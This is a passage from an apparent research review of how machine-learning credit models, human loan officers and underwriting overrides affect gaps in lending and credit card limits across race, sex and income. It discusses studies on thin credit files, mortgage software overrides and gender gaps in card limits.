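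To separate the effect of flexibility from that of proxies for race, Fuster and colleagues added race to the traditional model as well. If the random forest's main advantage had been its ability to infer race from other variables, adding race should have made the regression about as accurate. They concluded that flexibility explained most of the change. Removing proxies would therefore have prevented little of the widening in their data. That may not hold for a card issuer with data on shopping or app use, which offers many more ways to guess a person's sex or race than a mortgage file does.

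### A new model against an old credit score

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Credit Scores*. Using records of a million US households from the credit bureau Experian, they built a model that combines a neural network with a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its 79 inputs all come from the credit file. Like a conventional credit score, it predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later.

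The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The credit score had an AUC of 0.856, and the new model had one of 0.906.

Much of the improvement came from sorting people with poor scores more accurately. Of those with "subprime" scores between 500 and 600, 44% defaulted. The new model moved 22% of them up into the next risk class, "near prime", and only 17% of the people it moved there defaulted. Such a move could greatly improve someone's access to credit. After adjustment for age and location, 38% of subprime borrowers had a credit card, against 67% of near-prime borrowers, and average card limits were about $7,700 for subprime borrowers and $19,800 for near-prime borrowers. Lenders would adjust their terms if they all adopted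 a new score, so these differences are only a rough guide to what someone would gain by moving up.

Albanesi and Vamossy then ranked everyone from 1 to 100 by each method and estimated whose rank changed. Their regressions imply the following average changes.

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| Everyone else | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Under 30 | +2.8 | −1.8 |
| 30 or older | +0.5 | −5.1 |
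| Living in mostly Black or Hispanic ZIP codes | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Living elsewhere | +0.6 | −4.5 |

One step in the ranking equals about 5.5 credit score points, so low-income people who repaid gained the equivalent of 33 points. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this gain to the model's better separation of good and bad risks within the low-income group. But the gap between people who repaid and people who defaulted grew by almost the same amount in both income groups, 6.8 steps and 6.3. The larger effect is that the new model ranked low-income people more favorably as a group. Even low-income people who later defaulted fell by less than one step, while other defaulters fell by more than six.

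The likely reason is that the new model relies less on things that young and poor people tend to lack. The length of the credit history accounts for 8% of the variation in its rankings, while credit scoring companies put it at 15% for their own scores. Recent applications and the mix of credit types account for 5% each in the new model, compared with 10% each in the companies' scores. The comparison is loose, because one set of figures comes from a statistical analysis of the model and the other from a company's website for consumers.

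The result for race is much less secure. Experian's data do not include race, so the researchers used ZIP codes where more than half of residents are Black or Hispanic. They also matched some records to mortgage data that include race. In the matched sample, Black and Hispanic borrowers did worse under the new model, by about one step relative to everyone else, and the loss was nearly as large among those who repaid. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that mortgage holders are an unusual group, because a mortgage improves a conventional score but counts for less in their model. The ZIP code measure may also capture the effect of living in a certain neighborhood, which white residents share.

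The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Both find that, among mortgage borrowers of known race, the new model leaves Black and Hispanic borrowers worse off relative to others. The remaining difference probably comes from what each study compares. Fuster and colleagues estimated both of their models on the same data, so only the method changed. Albanesi and Vamossy's benchmark is a commercial score built on unknown data of unknown age. Scoring companies may also require a score to move in directions that customers would find sensible. Dropping such constraints, or using newer data, could account for some of the improvement. Albanesi and Vamossy also measure people's rank, so low-income people can rise only if others fall, whereas Fuster and colleagues measure predicted risk and the interest rates that follow from it.

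Albanesi and Vamossy's comparison better fits an issuer that sets limits by applying expert rules to a bureau score. If an issuer already has a good scorecard fitted to its own customers, its position is more like the one Fuster and colleagues studied.

### What a thin file leaves out

A risk model is limited by the records it has. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to property and marketing data and inferred race from names and addresses. Among mortgage applicants, a widely used credit score had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Such a score may be right on average for these groups but wrong more often about individuals in them.

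The gap in accuracy could come from the model or the data. A model fitted mostly to white and better-off borrowers might miss patterns that hold for other people, and a model tailored to those people should then do better. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training separate models for minority and low-income applicants, and then by giving the groups equal weight in a shared model. They used a simple regression on 35 variables and two kinds of machine learning on 219. None of this noticeably reduced the gap. The machine learning models predicted who belonged to a minority or had a low income better than the regression did, but their accuracy gaps were about the same size, so proxies for these traits made little difference here too.

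The data mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people who had only ever had one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have had only one or two. Such differences in credit files explained roughly half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest was among people with clean records, whose first default is hard to predict. Adding payday loan records did not help. Less stable incomes may be part of the explanation, though Blattner and Nelson call their evidence only suggestive.

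An unreliable score can hurt applicants even if it is too high as often as it is too low. A sensible lender will give less weight to such a score and fall back on what it knows about applicants of that kind. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, with the score as the only signal, the lender's estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (score's precision × score + prior precision × average applicant) ÷ (score's precision + prior precision)

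The lender estimates an applicant's creditworthiness by averaging the credit score with a prior, the average for similar applicants, and weighting each by its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so the prior counts for more when similar applicants are much alike. Suppose the prior is 600 points, the lender's cutoff is 660, and someone applies with a score of 700. If the score is three times as precise as the prior, the estimate is 675 and the lender approves. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the typical error in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority mortgage applicants as for others. If the error in this applicant's score were 2.2 times as large, the estimate would be 638 and the lender would refuse. That larger error raises the score needed for approval from 680 to 757.

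If the average applicant were above the cutoff, the effect would reverse, and people with poor but unreliable scores would get loans. Thin files therefore do the most harm where the lender refuses by default. They should affect card limits similarly, by pulling everyone with a short record toward the same modest amount.

To measure the damage in mortgages, Blattner and Nelson estimated how often borrowers who barely qualify default. Banks approve more applicants shortly before government examinations that check whether they lend in poorer areas, so the study used these extra borrowers to represent those at the margin. About 6.9% of marginal minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of other marginal borrowers. The similar rates mean that banks were holding both groups to roughly the same standard. This is the mortgage equivalent of testing whether the last dollar lent is equally profitable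 for each group. Yet banks approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others.

According to the estimated model, making scores equally precise would raise the approval rate of minority applicants by 8 points and close about half of that gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from lenders refusing fewer people who were good enough risks. For low-income applicants the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify more people whom the lender should refuse. When Blattner and Nelson instead had the lender decide on the credit score alone, the gap in mistaken refusals grew. This result is a concern for credit cards, because card issuers generally check much less about an applicant than mortgage lenders do.

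Albanesi and Vamossy argue that a better algorithm can help people with thin files. In their data, the accuracy gap between mostly minority ZIP codes and the rest fell from 6.2 points with the credit score to 2.9 with the new model. For the lowest income group, it fell from 13.2 to 5.3. They also calculated that if people in the minority ZIP codes had credit histories as long and varied as other people's, the credit score's AUC for this group would rise by 0.019 and the new model's by only 0.004, so the new model already handled short histories fairly well.

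One reason for the disagreement is that Blattner and Nelson's machine learning models were only about as accurate as the commercial score. They tested whether fitting a model differently would close the gap, not what a substantially better model would do. Albanesi and Vamossy had a better model, but they tested it on everyone with a credit record, including the 8% who were already at least 90 days behind. Recognizing these people is easy and of little use to an issuer, which would hardly offer them a card. Albanesi and Vamossy also count a file as thin if it covers less than ten years or fewer than three kinds of credit. That definition includes 93% of the lowest income group, many of whom must have much more on file than one new card.

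It seems that older scores waste some of the information in short credit files and that a better algorithm can recover it. But Albanesi and Vamossy cite a CFPB estimate that 11% of US consumers have no credit score, and a new way of processing credit files doesn't help them because they have no usable file.

### Repayment that nobody observes

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson got around this by tracking refused mortgage applicants' other debts. More than 90% of all applicants had another loan or card, so the researchers could record whether they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan within two years.

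This works because most people have borrowed something before they apply for a mortgage. A person applying for a first credit card often hasn't. If the issuer refuses, the applicant's file stays empty, and the next issuer has no more information than the first. Blattner and Nelson call the result "credit score hysteresis", borrowing a term for effects that outlast their cause. Lenders may have stopped discriminating against a group years ago, but its members will still have thinner files if earlier refusals kept them from building a record.

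The few people with thin files who did get a card may be unusual, perhaps because they had savings at the same bank, so a model trained on them may predict poorly for those the bank turned away. Unlike a mortgage lender, a card issuer can cheaply test such applicants by opening an account with a $500 limit and seeing whether the customer repays. In the worst case, it loses about $500. This approach, known as low-and-grow, also gives the customer a credit record, though the low limit can cause a problem of its own.

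### From the limit to the score

Someone who owes $500 on a card with a $1,000 limit has a utilization of 50%. With a $5,000 limit, the same debt would be a utilization of 10%. High utilization lowers credit scores; it is part of a category called "amounts owed" that accounts for about 30% of the variation in scores. Two people who owe the same amount and pay equally promptly can therefore have different scores because one person's issuer set a higher limit. The lower score makes it harder to get more cards and higher limits, which keeps utilization high.

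This loop can affect even transactors, who pay their balance in full each month. Issuers usually report the balance on the monthly statement, before the customer has paid it, so a person who puts $400 of groceries on a $500 card has a reported utilization of 80%, even if they have never paid interest.

High utilization predicts default, since people in financial trouble tend to use up their credit. But utilization can also be high because an earlier lender cautiously set a low limit, and then it is weak evidence about the borrower. A flexible model that has both the balance and the limit could in principle rate $400 owed on a $500 card as less risky than $8,000 owed on a $10,000 card, even though both are at 80% utilization. However, the model may also count a small limit as a bad sign.

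Albanesi and Vamossy's model could make the loop stronger or weaker. It relies less on the length of the credit history, which helps young people, but amounts owed account for 49% of the variation in its rankings. That category has 43 of the model's 79 variables, and their results don't show how much of the 49% comes from utilization or how far a higher limit alone would move someone up the rankings. An issuer could find out how a higher limit affects scores by raising some customers' limits at random and tracking their scores.

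### When the loan ends in default

More credit helps a person's record only if they can repay. In a simulation in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, requiring equal approval rates across groups could lower the average credit score of Black applicants. In the paper's theory, as a bank lends to more members of a group, starting with the safest, the group's average score first rises, then levels off, and finally falls. If lending stops being profitable before it stops raising borrowers' expected scores, a bank that only maximizes profit never lends enough to bring the average below where it started, but a fairness rule can make it lend that much.

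This safeguard may fail for high-interest credit cards. In the simulation, a loan stopped raising the borrower's expected score once the chance of default reached one in three. At 27.5% interest, a lender that recovers nothing after a default breaks even at a default risk of about 22%, so it stops lending before that point. At 65%, the highest rate in Rappi's simulator, it breaks even at a default risk of 39%. It could then profit by lending to customers whose scores would fall on average, even without a fairness rule that encouraged such loans. The two thresholds are equal at an interest rate of 50%.

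Equalizing approval rates only among people who would repay is usually more cautious, but if good payers in the disadvantaged group already have the higher approval rate, it can lead the bank to approve fewer people in that group than it would for profit alone. If the bank underestimates how well a group repays, it has been lending that group too little, and a fairness rule can increase lending further before it does harm. *Delayed Impact* also proposes that the bank aim for the highest average score in the disadvantaged group instead of equality, with a limit on how much profit it gives up. Such a bank would stop lending before the average began to fall. It would need good estimates of how loans affect people's scores, which are hardest to get for people with little credit history.

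*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same kind of model to examine when fairer lending also pays off for the lender. For example, a lender that loses 4 on a default and earns 1 on a repaid loan breaks even on people with an 80% chance of repaying. If it refuses such a person, it earns nothing now or later. If it lends and the person repays, their chance of repaying next time might rise to 85%, and a second loan would then earn 0.25 on average. Since 80% of these borrowers reach the second loan, the lender gains 0.20 per person on average by making the first one.

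The researchers prove that a lender in this position does better later if it gives some weight to fairness, provided the fairness measure looks only at how the worse-off group fares. With such a measure, no group's approval rate falls. If the lender instead aims to equalize the groups, it may do so partly by refusing more people in the better-off group, and the result holds only if the gains from one group exceed the losses from the other. On the same 2003 credit scores that *Delayed Impact* used, small weights on fairness were worse for the lender than larger ones and did not benefit the disadvantaged group.

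The comparison counts the lender's losses only after borrowers' scores have changed, so it leaves out the cost of the first round of loans. In the example, a borrower with a 78% chance of repaying loses the lender 0.10 on the first loan and, if repaying again adds five points, brings in about 0.12 on the second. At 77%, the first loan loses 0.15 and the second brings in only 0.08. The lender therefore recovers its initial loss on only a narrow band of borrowers here, although the band would widen if customers stayed for many loans, as cardholders often do.

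Valdrighi and colleagues also show that the lender's results can improve while borrowers' prospects get worse. This can happen if the lender judges its model by accuracy, counting both mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals as errors. A borrower near the cutoff is hard to classify. If that person defaults and their score drops, the lender can refuse them with confidence, and its error rate falls.

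## Comparisons of human and automated lending decisions

Fuster and colleagues, like Albanesi and Vamossy, compared one statistical model with another. Other researchers have compared models with people, such as loan officers who decide on applications or underwriters who overrule the software. These studies cover personal loans, mortgages, car loans and business credit rather than cards, but they give some idea of how much unequal treatment comes from human discretion and how the gaps between groups change when a lender removes it.

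Automation can change gaps in approval rates between groups by leaving less room for prejudice, by predicting repayment better, and by changing who applies. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same finances apply to a bank, and its loan officers approve 35 of the men and 29 of the women. The bank then replaces the officers with software that approves 35 of each. The gap disappears, although the software may predict repayment no better than the officers did. The bank then starts taking applications by phone. Another 100 women apply, most of them with lower incomes, and 15 of them get a loan. The bank now approves 50 of 200 women, or 25%, compared with 35% of the men. Comparing approval rates before and after automation would suggest that it had hurt women, because the gap grew from 6 points to 10, even though 21 more women have a loan.

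### Loan officers in Chile

Testing for prejudice requires applicants who differ only in the trait of interest. Researchers who study hiring can send out invented résumés, but banks check an applicant's identity. For *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) therefore recruited 404 real people in Chile, aged 25 to 35. The men and women had similar incomes, education, debts and credit histories. Each participant received four requests to email to randomly chosen loan officers, for loans of random amounts between $1,500 and $13,500. Most requests went to banks where the applicant was not a customer. Some participants had joined to campaign against discrimination, so the researchers gave everyone standard texts, forbade negotiation and collected all the replies.

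The participants sent about 1,300 requests. Officers answered 86% of them, with little difference between men and women overall. They approved about 35% of the men's requests and 29% of the women's. This gap of 6.4 percentage points is as large as the one between applicants in the fourth and seventh tenths of the income distribution. Montoya and colleagues estimate that banks lost $1,785 in profit on a typical request refused because of the applicant's sex.

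Most of the gap between men's and women's approval rates came from a minority of loan officers. In a survey two months earlier, officers had described their ideal mix of male and female clients and named the main problem they had with each sex. Among those whose answers favored men, women's approval rate was 54% lower than men's. Officers without this preference treated men and women about equally.

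In an experiment within the survey, half of the officers read that, according to official statistics, women in Chile repay more reliably than men. This should have reduced discrimination if officers had been refusing women because they wrongly thought them riskier. In the 2020 version of the study, officers who favored men discriminated even more after reading the statistics. The published version, by Montoya and colleagues (2026), reports that biased officers updated their beliefs but discriminated as much as before. The information did not reduce discrimination by these officers in either version, which is an argument for taking such decisions away from them.

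The bias against women would probably not have shown up in ordinary lending records. Montoya and colleagues also had the Chilean regulator's data on every installment loan request from 2013 to 2016. After they adjusted for income, debts, credit score and other characteristics, men and women had nearly the same approval rates, even among young applicants who asked for similar amounts. But the records don't show how a bank assigned requests to its officers. Equal approval rates could also hide a tougher standard for women if the women who applied were safer than their files suggested. Alternatively, emails from strangers who can't negotiate may bring out more prejudice than ordinary applications do.

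The experiment had no automated lender, so it measures the discrimination that a bank could remove but not how the bank's software would treat applicants. A model trained on these officers' past approvals, like the one trained on the Venezuelan committee's decisions, could reproduce their habits.

### When people can adjust a model's decision

Many lenders combine a model with human judgment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this with credit lines, which work much like card limits, although the borrowers were businesses. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let customers pay for goods later. The suppliers used the Credit2B service, whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended the most that the customer should owe. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could adjust the recommended line with an on-screen slider.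 The other half saw only a fixed number, though some could depart from it within their companies' rules.

Suppliers with the slider strayed further from the recommendations. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts. Over the next three months, their customers' credit risk improved compared with that of customers whose suppliers had no slider. The improvement came entirely from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no social media. Human judgment had no noticeable benefit for other firms. When competing hard for a customer, suppliers with the slider took on worse risks but also won more orders.

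Human knowledge helped most with very opaque firms, about which the model had the least data. These firms are the business equivalent of people with thin credit files. Prejudice is also hard to detect in such cases, because the record contains little that could contradict a bad decision. But these suppliers had the advantage of dealing with their customers regularly and seeing their orders, while a bank employee who reviews a card application has usually never met the applicant.

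Human underwriters do less well without such private knowledge. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Humans performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. The algorithm's advantage was also larger at cutoffs where an underwriter's own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

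The 140,000 applications were randomly assigned to the algorithm or to human underwriters, so differences between the applicants can't explain these results. But the results combine the effects of better prediction and of removing human discretion. According to the 2020 version by Jansen and colleagues, the algorithm's loans also had higher interest rates, so part of the extra profit may have come from charging borrowers more. The main results cover profit and default, not sex or race, and a more profitable model could still widen the gaps between groups.

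According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a research presentation about a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, people made the lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions with the help of the model's recommendations. In the related paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the officers added more profit when they used soft information, such as an impression of the owner's character, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. The lender's return to human judgment suggests that it saw some value in it, but prejudice can easily influence an impression of someone's character.

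How staff use a recommendation may matter as much as whether they can overrule it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when he encouraged them to evaluate the AI's advice critically instead of accepting it automatically. Some of their disagreements with the AI led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. The Chilean officers' discretion, by contrast, harmed women. Lu's result suggests that an override can correct a model's mistakes if the person has to think about why the model might be wrong.

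### Mortgage underwriters and their software

US mortgage data can show how overrides affect racial gaps, because larger lenders must report both the underwriting software's recommendation and their own decision. Most use software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which buy or insure mortgages. Its inputs include the applicant's credit history, savings, debts and down payment, but it may not use race or neighborhood. Utilization is also an input, so a low card limit can count against someone who later applies for a mortgage. An underwriter at the lender then makes the final decision.

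*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. The gap would have been about the same if lenders had followed their underwriting software. Lenders refused applicants in every group more often than the software did, so following it might have given more people of every race a mortgage. However, some of the additional refusals were unavoidable, for example because an applicant could not document their income.

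The software's recommendations do not explain all of the lenders' decisions. Many lenders add "overlays", their own stricter standards, such as a higher minimum credit score. Bhutta and colleagues therefore compared applicants with increasingly similar files.

| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
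| Also similar credit scores, debts, incomes and down payments, at the same lender | 2 points | 1 point |

The gap for Asian applicants in the last comparison was 1.4 points. A gap of two points amounts to about one in nine refusals of Black applicants. Overrides contributed because lenders were more likely to refuse a minority applicant whom the software had approved, and more likely to approve a white applicant whom it had rejected. An examiner who looked only at refusals would miss the second kind of override.

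Bhutta and colleagues think the last 2 points overstate discrimination. The software, which is not given applicants' race, was also 1.5 points less likely to approve a Black applicant than a white one with the same recorded finances. It must have used something missing from the data, perhaps savings. They also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for minorities, and the most lenient ones had almost none. In a smaller sample of lenders, loans from the stricter ones also performed better, even after adjustment for the recorded risk. These results fit the idea that part of the gap comes from strict but race-neutral standards applied to things the data omit.

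However, biased judgment could also explain this pattern, because a stricter lender probably refuses more people by judgment, and bias would then produce a larger gap. The argument from the software is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software treated them almost the same as white applicants with similar finances. For them, the hidden difference would have to be in something the software does not consider. Lenders often said they had refused these applicants because the application was incomplete or they could not verify the information. Bhutta and colleagues found that minority borrowers who got a mortgage received poorer service. Some refused applicants may likewise have submitted incomplete or unverifiable applications because nobody helped them.

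The remaining gap was no smaller, and possibly larger, at fintechs, which automate more of the process. This suggests that underwriters' personal dislike of minority applicants does not explain much of it. A well-known study led by Alicia Munnell found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage points in the early 1990s, so the gap has shrunk considerably since then. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair lending laws, but automated underwriting spread over the same period, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

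Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used data on nearly all US mortgage applications and also found that the gaps shrink after adjustment for creditworthiness. They call the remaining gaps "economically meaningful". This description is compatible with the finding that most of the gap comes from recorded risk, because a small share of millions of applications is still many people.

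### The price of automated lending

Automation could also change what borrowers pay. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had taken over or that the FHA had insured. Lenders bear little of the default risk on these loans, so they have little reason to charge riskier borrowers more. Black and Hispanic borrowers nevertheless paid higher interest rates than others with equivalent risk, especially in neighborhoods with many minority residents. The extra cost came to more than $450 million a year.

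Fintechs had rate gaps similar to other lenders' on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. Their gaps were smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019. These published results support a much narrower advantage than a 2019 draft, which had become known for the claim that fintechs discriminated 40% less. Even without prejudice, a pricing algorithm can learn to charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers. If such people are more common in one group, automation can preserve the gap.

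Researchers disagree about the size of the original gap. A borrower can lower a mortgage's interest rate by paying "discount points" up front. On a $200,000 loan, one point costs $2,000. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, used data on points and fees as well as rates, and found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but less in points, and that the two differences offset each other. Lenders offered everyone the same choices between rates and points, so people may have chosen differently because some had less cash or preferred to keep it. Later, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found an unexplained rate difference of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

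Cards have no discount points, and issuers vary limits between customers more than they vary rates. The pricing evidence is therefore more relevant to limits. A profit-maximizing formula for limits, like Rappi's, can also result in unequal treatment without prejudice.

### Reaching borrowers whom banks had not served

The strongest case for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which provided $806 billion in loans to small US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had no credit risk to predict. Better default models therefore cannot explain why some lenders served Black-owned businesses more than others did.

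Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that Black-owned firms got their PPP loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. An earlier version, *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, compared firms in the same ZIP code and industry with loans of similar size and date, and found that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech lender. The comparison includes only firms that got loans, so it does not measure how many Black-owned firms failed to get one anywhere.

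The study's evidence on banks is more telling. After traditional banks automated their loan processing, their PPP lending to Black-owned firms increased. Howell and colleagues identify three reasons why automation could have this effect. It makes small loans worth processing, it lets a bank serve places far from its branches, and it removes human bias from the decision. The first two would help Black-owned firms even if no bank employee had ever been prejudiced, because they bring in borrowers whom the bank had found too costly to serve. The link with racial hostility points to prejudice as well. Howell and colleagues also report that application behavior, existing bank relationships, business performance and fraud rates cannot fully explain their findings. (One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, a company that sells automation to lenders.)

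Processing costs matter for cards too. A bank could not afford to have an underwriter spend an hour on an account with a $500 limit, so low-and-grow depends on cheap automated decisions. But a card issuer, unlike a PPP lender, loses money when customers default, so it has to predict repayment, which is hard to do for applicants with thin files. An automated card issuer may therefore refuse someone whom an automated PPP lender would have served.

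### What people still decide about cards

Because software already makes most of the decisions at large US card issuers, much of the gain from removing prejudiced loan officers has probably already occurred there. Replacing an expert rule with a learned policy won't repeat that gain. It may still be available where people make the decisions, as at some small banks and at Venezolano de Crédito.

Prejudice in manual reviews could still affect who gets credit. If staff at an issuer review 10% of applications and are as biased as the Chilean officers, with a gap of 6.4 points, they would add roughly 0.6 points to the overall gap in approval rates. If thin files send 20% of the women's applications to manual review, the approval rate for women as a group would fall by about 1.3 points. Either effect is small next to the 9-point gap that mortgage software would produce alone, but it would be concentrated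 among people with few other ways to get credit. Staff can also single out a small group, as the CFPB found when Citi employees discriminated against card applicants whose surnames they took to be Armenian.

Automated decisions also depend on human judgment, because someone at the issuer decides which incomes count, what score an applicant needs and how high a first limit may be. A badly chosen rule can affect more people than a prejudiced loan officer, since it applies to every applicant rather than only those the officer sees. The mortgage overlays show that a strict standard can disadvantage minority applicants more than others even when the lender applies it to everyone. Such a standard may still be justified if it reduces defaults, as some of the overlays seem to, so the issuer has to check whether it does.

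Limits leave more room for discretion than approvals do, because an employee can raise a limit by any amount. When a customer appeals a refusal or asks for a higher limit, staff may ask for more documents, explain what is missing, or make an exception. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment made larger increases than cuts, and mortgage lenders were more willing to overlook negative software recommendations when applicants were white. If card staff behaved similarly, unequal limits could come mostly from favors to some customers, and few of the others would have a refusal to complain about. An issuer could check for this by recording both the limit its software proposed and the limit the customer received, then comparing the differences across groups.

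## Credit limits held by women, men and racial groups

Outsiders rarely see both the limit an issuer's software proposed and the limit the customer received, but they can sometimes see the limits people hold. These limits result from years of decisions by several issuers and by cardholders, who choose where to apply and which cards to keep. Records of these limits are therefore good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of its causes.

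Researchers report two kinds of gap in credit limits. A raw gap is the difference between two groups' average limits. An adjusted gap is the difference between people in the two groups who are alike in certain recorded ways, such as income and credit score. The size of the adjusted gap depends heavily on which characteristics are held equal, so it may not equal the part of the gap due to discrimination.

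### Women's and men's total limits

US credit records do not include sex, but mortgage records do. In *Gender Differences in Credit Card Limits* (2023, revised late 2025), Blascak and Tranfaglia matched the two sets of records for about a million people who had taken out a mortgage alone. They left out joint mortgages because they could not tell which credit record belonged to which borrower. For each person, they added up the limits on all bank-issued cards. Their main comparison covers 530,122 people between 2006 and 2016, each observed two years after the mortgage began.

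Men's total credit limits averaged $30,079 and women's $28,544, a raw gap of about 5%. Both groups had an average credit score of 723, but men's income averaged $99,000 and women's $72,000. The gap in limits was much smaller than the gap in income, partly because women had slightly more cards, an average of 3.38 compared with 3.22 for men. Women's average limit per card was lower, at $8,359 compared with $9,227.

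Except where noted in the table, the adjusted comparisons control for credit score, income, number of cards, age, race, state, year and mortgage size relative to home value.

| Comparison | Women's total limit relative to men's |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −$1,535 |
| All adjustments | −$1,312 |
| All except income | −$3,218 |
| All except number of cards | +$317 |

The gap in the last row depends on comparing women and men with the same number of cards. A woman with four $7,500 cards can borrow $30,000, as can a man with three $10,000 cards. But this comparison matches her with men who have four cards and typically more than $30,000 in credit, so it shows a gap. Blascak and Tranfaglia think it is the right comparison because the limit on a new card depends on how many cards the applicant already has. It is reasonable for studying how much credit issuers give on each card, but the number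 of cards also affects how much people can borrow in total. When the number of cards isn't held equal, women had slightly more total credit than men with similar finances. Some of these women may have opened an extra card because their first ones had low limits, a disadvantage that isn't visible in total credit.

Most of the gap between men's and women's credit limits comes from people with very high limits. In most years, the 90th-percentile limit (which only a tenth of people exceed) was over $3,400 higher for men than for women. In the lowest 30% of the distribution, women's limits were equal to men's or up to $300 higher. The median limit was higher for men in 2006, higher for women by as much as $300 in some years after 2010, and higher for men again in 2014 and 2015. A quarter of the sample had limits above $40,000, and another $3,400 would probably make little difference to most people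 with limits that high.

A gap of that size would matter far more to someone close to their limit, but the sample represents such people poorly. It consists of sole mortgage borrowers, who have higher credit scores, more cards and higher limits than the general population. The study has little bearing on women who rent, have little credit history or cannot get a card at all.

### What the decomposition can explain

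Blascak and Tranfaglia looked for causes using the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps. It fits separate regressions for men and women, then splits the difference in averages into a part due to different characteristics, a part due to different effects of the same characteristics, and a remainder.

Suppose limits depend only on income, and men earn $60,000 on average and have $300 of limit for every $1,000 of income, while women earn $50,000 and have $280 for every $1,000. Their average limits are then $18,000 and $14,000, a gap of $4,000. If women had men's incomes but kept their own rate, their average limit would rise by $2,800. If they kept their own incomes but had men's rate, it would rise by $1,000. The remaining $200 of the gap arises because income and the rate both differ.

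In the real data, the gap in credit limits to be explained was $1,499. Differences in the groups' characteristics accounted for $163 (11%), and differences in how those characteristics affected limits accounted for $1,313 (88%), leaving a remainder of $24.

Women's lower incomes widen the gap, while their larger number of cards narrows it. The two effects mostly offset each other, so the 11% is small even though income matters. This offset is also why leaving income out of the regression more than doubled the adjusted gap.

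The 88% could mean that issuers give women lower limits than men with the same record, but it also includes the effects of anything missing from the data, such as education, marital status, current employment and current income. The study has only the income on the mortgage application, which may have been filed years before or after an issuer set a card's limit. A woman who earned less when she opened her cards than when she bought her home would have a low limit for her recorded income, even if every issuer had treated her exactly like a man. The differences also don't all favor men, which complicates an explanation based on unequal treatment. An additional card or a better credit score was associated with a larger increase in credit for men, but additional income was associated with a larger increase for women. The result for additional cards largely restates that women's cards have lower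 limits.

Blascak and Tranfaglia tested whether jobs might explain the gap by looking at counties with mass layoffs, in which more than 50 workers claimed unemployment benefits against one employer. The adjusted gap in these counties was $278, too small to distinguish from zero. In 90% of these layoffs, more men than women lost their jobs. The gap was wider than usual in counties where layoffs affected women more, as would be expected if issuers respond to job losses.

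The gap between men's and women's total credit limits was about $1,000 smaller in counties with mass layoffs than in the full sample. A smaller gap is consistent with employment contributing to it, but the difference is implausibly large for layoffs alone to explain. Blascak and Tranfaglia cite research that found that losing a job in a mass layoff reduces a person's total limit by about $1,000, so nearly every man in those counties would have had to lose his job while the women kept theirs. These counties probably differed in other ways, and the data, which end in 2011, overlap with a severe recession. Employment very likely contributes to the gap, but its effect cannot be measured from this comparison.

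Women and men with similar incomes or credit scores were about equally likely to fall behind on payments. Because this is an average over all borrowers, it does not establish that issuers could safely lend more to women. A lender would need to know how a small change in a borrower's limit affects repayment.

### Card offers and later changes

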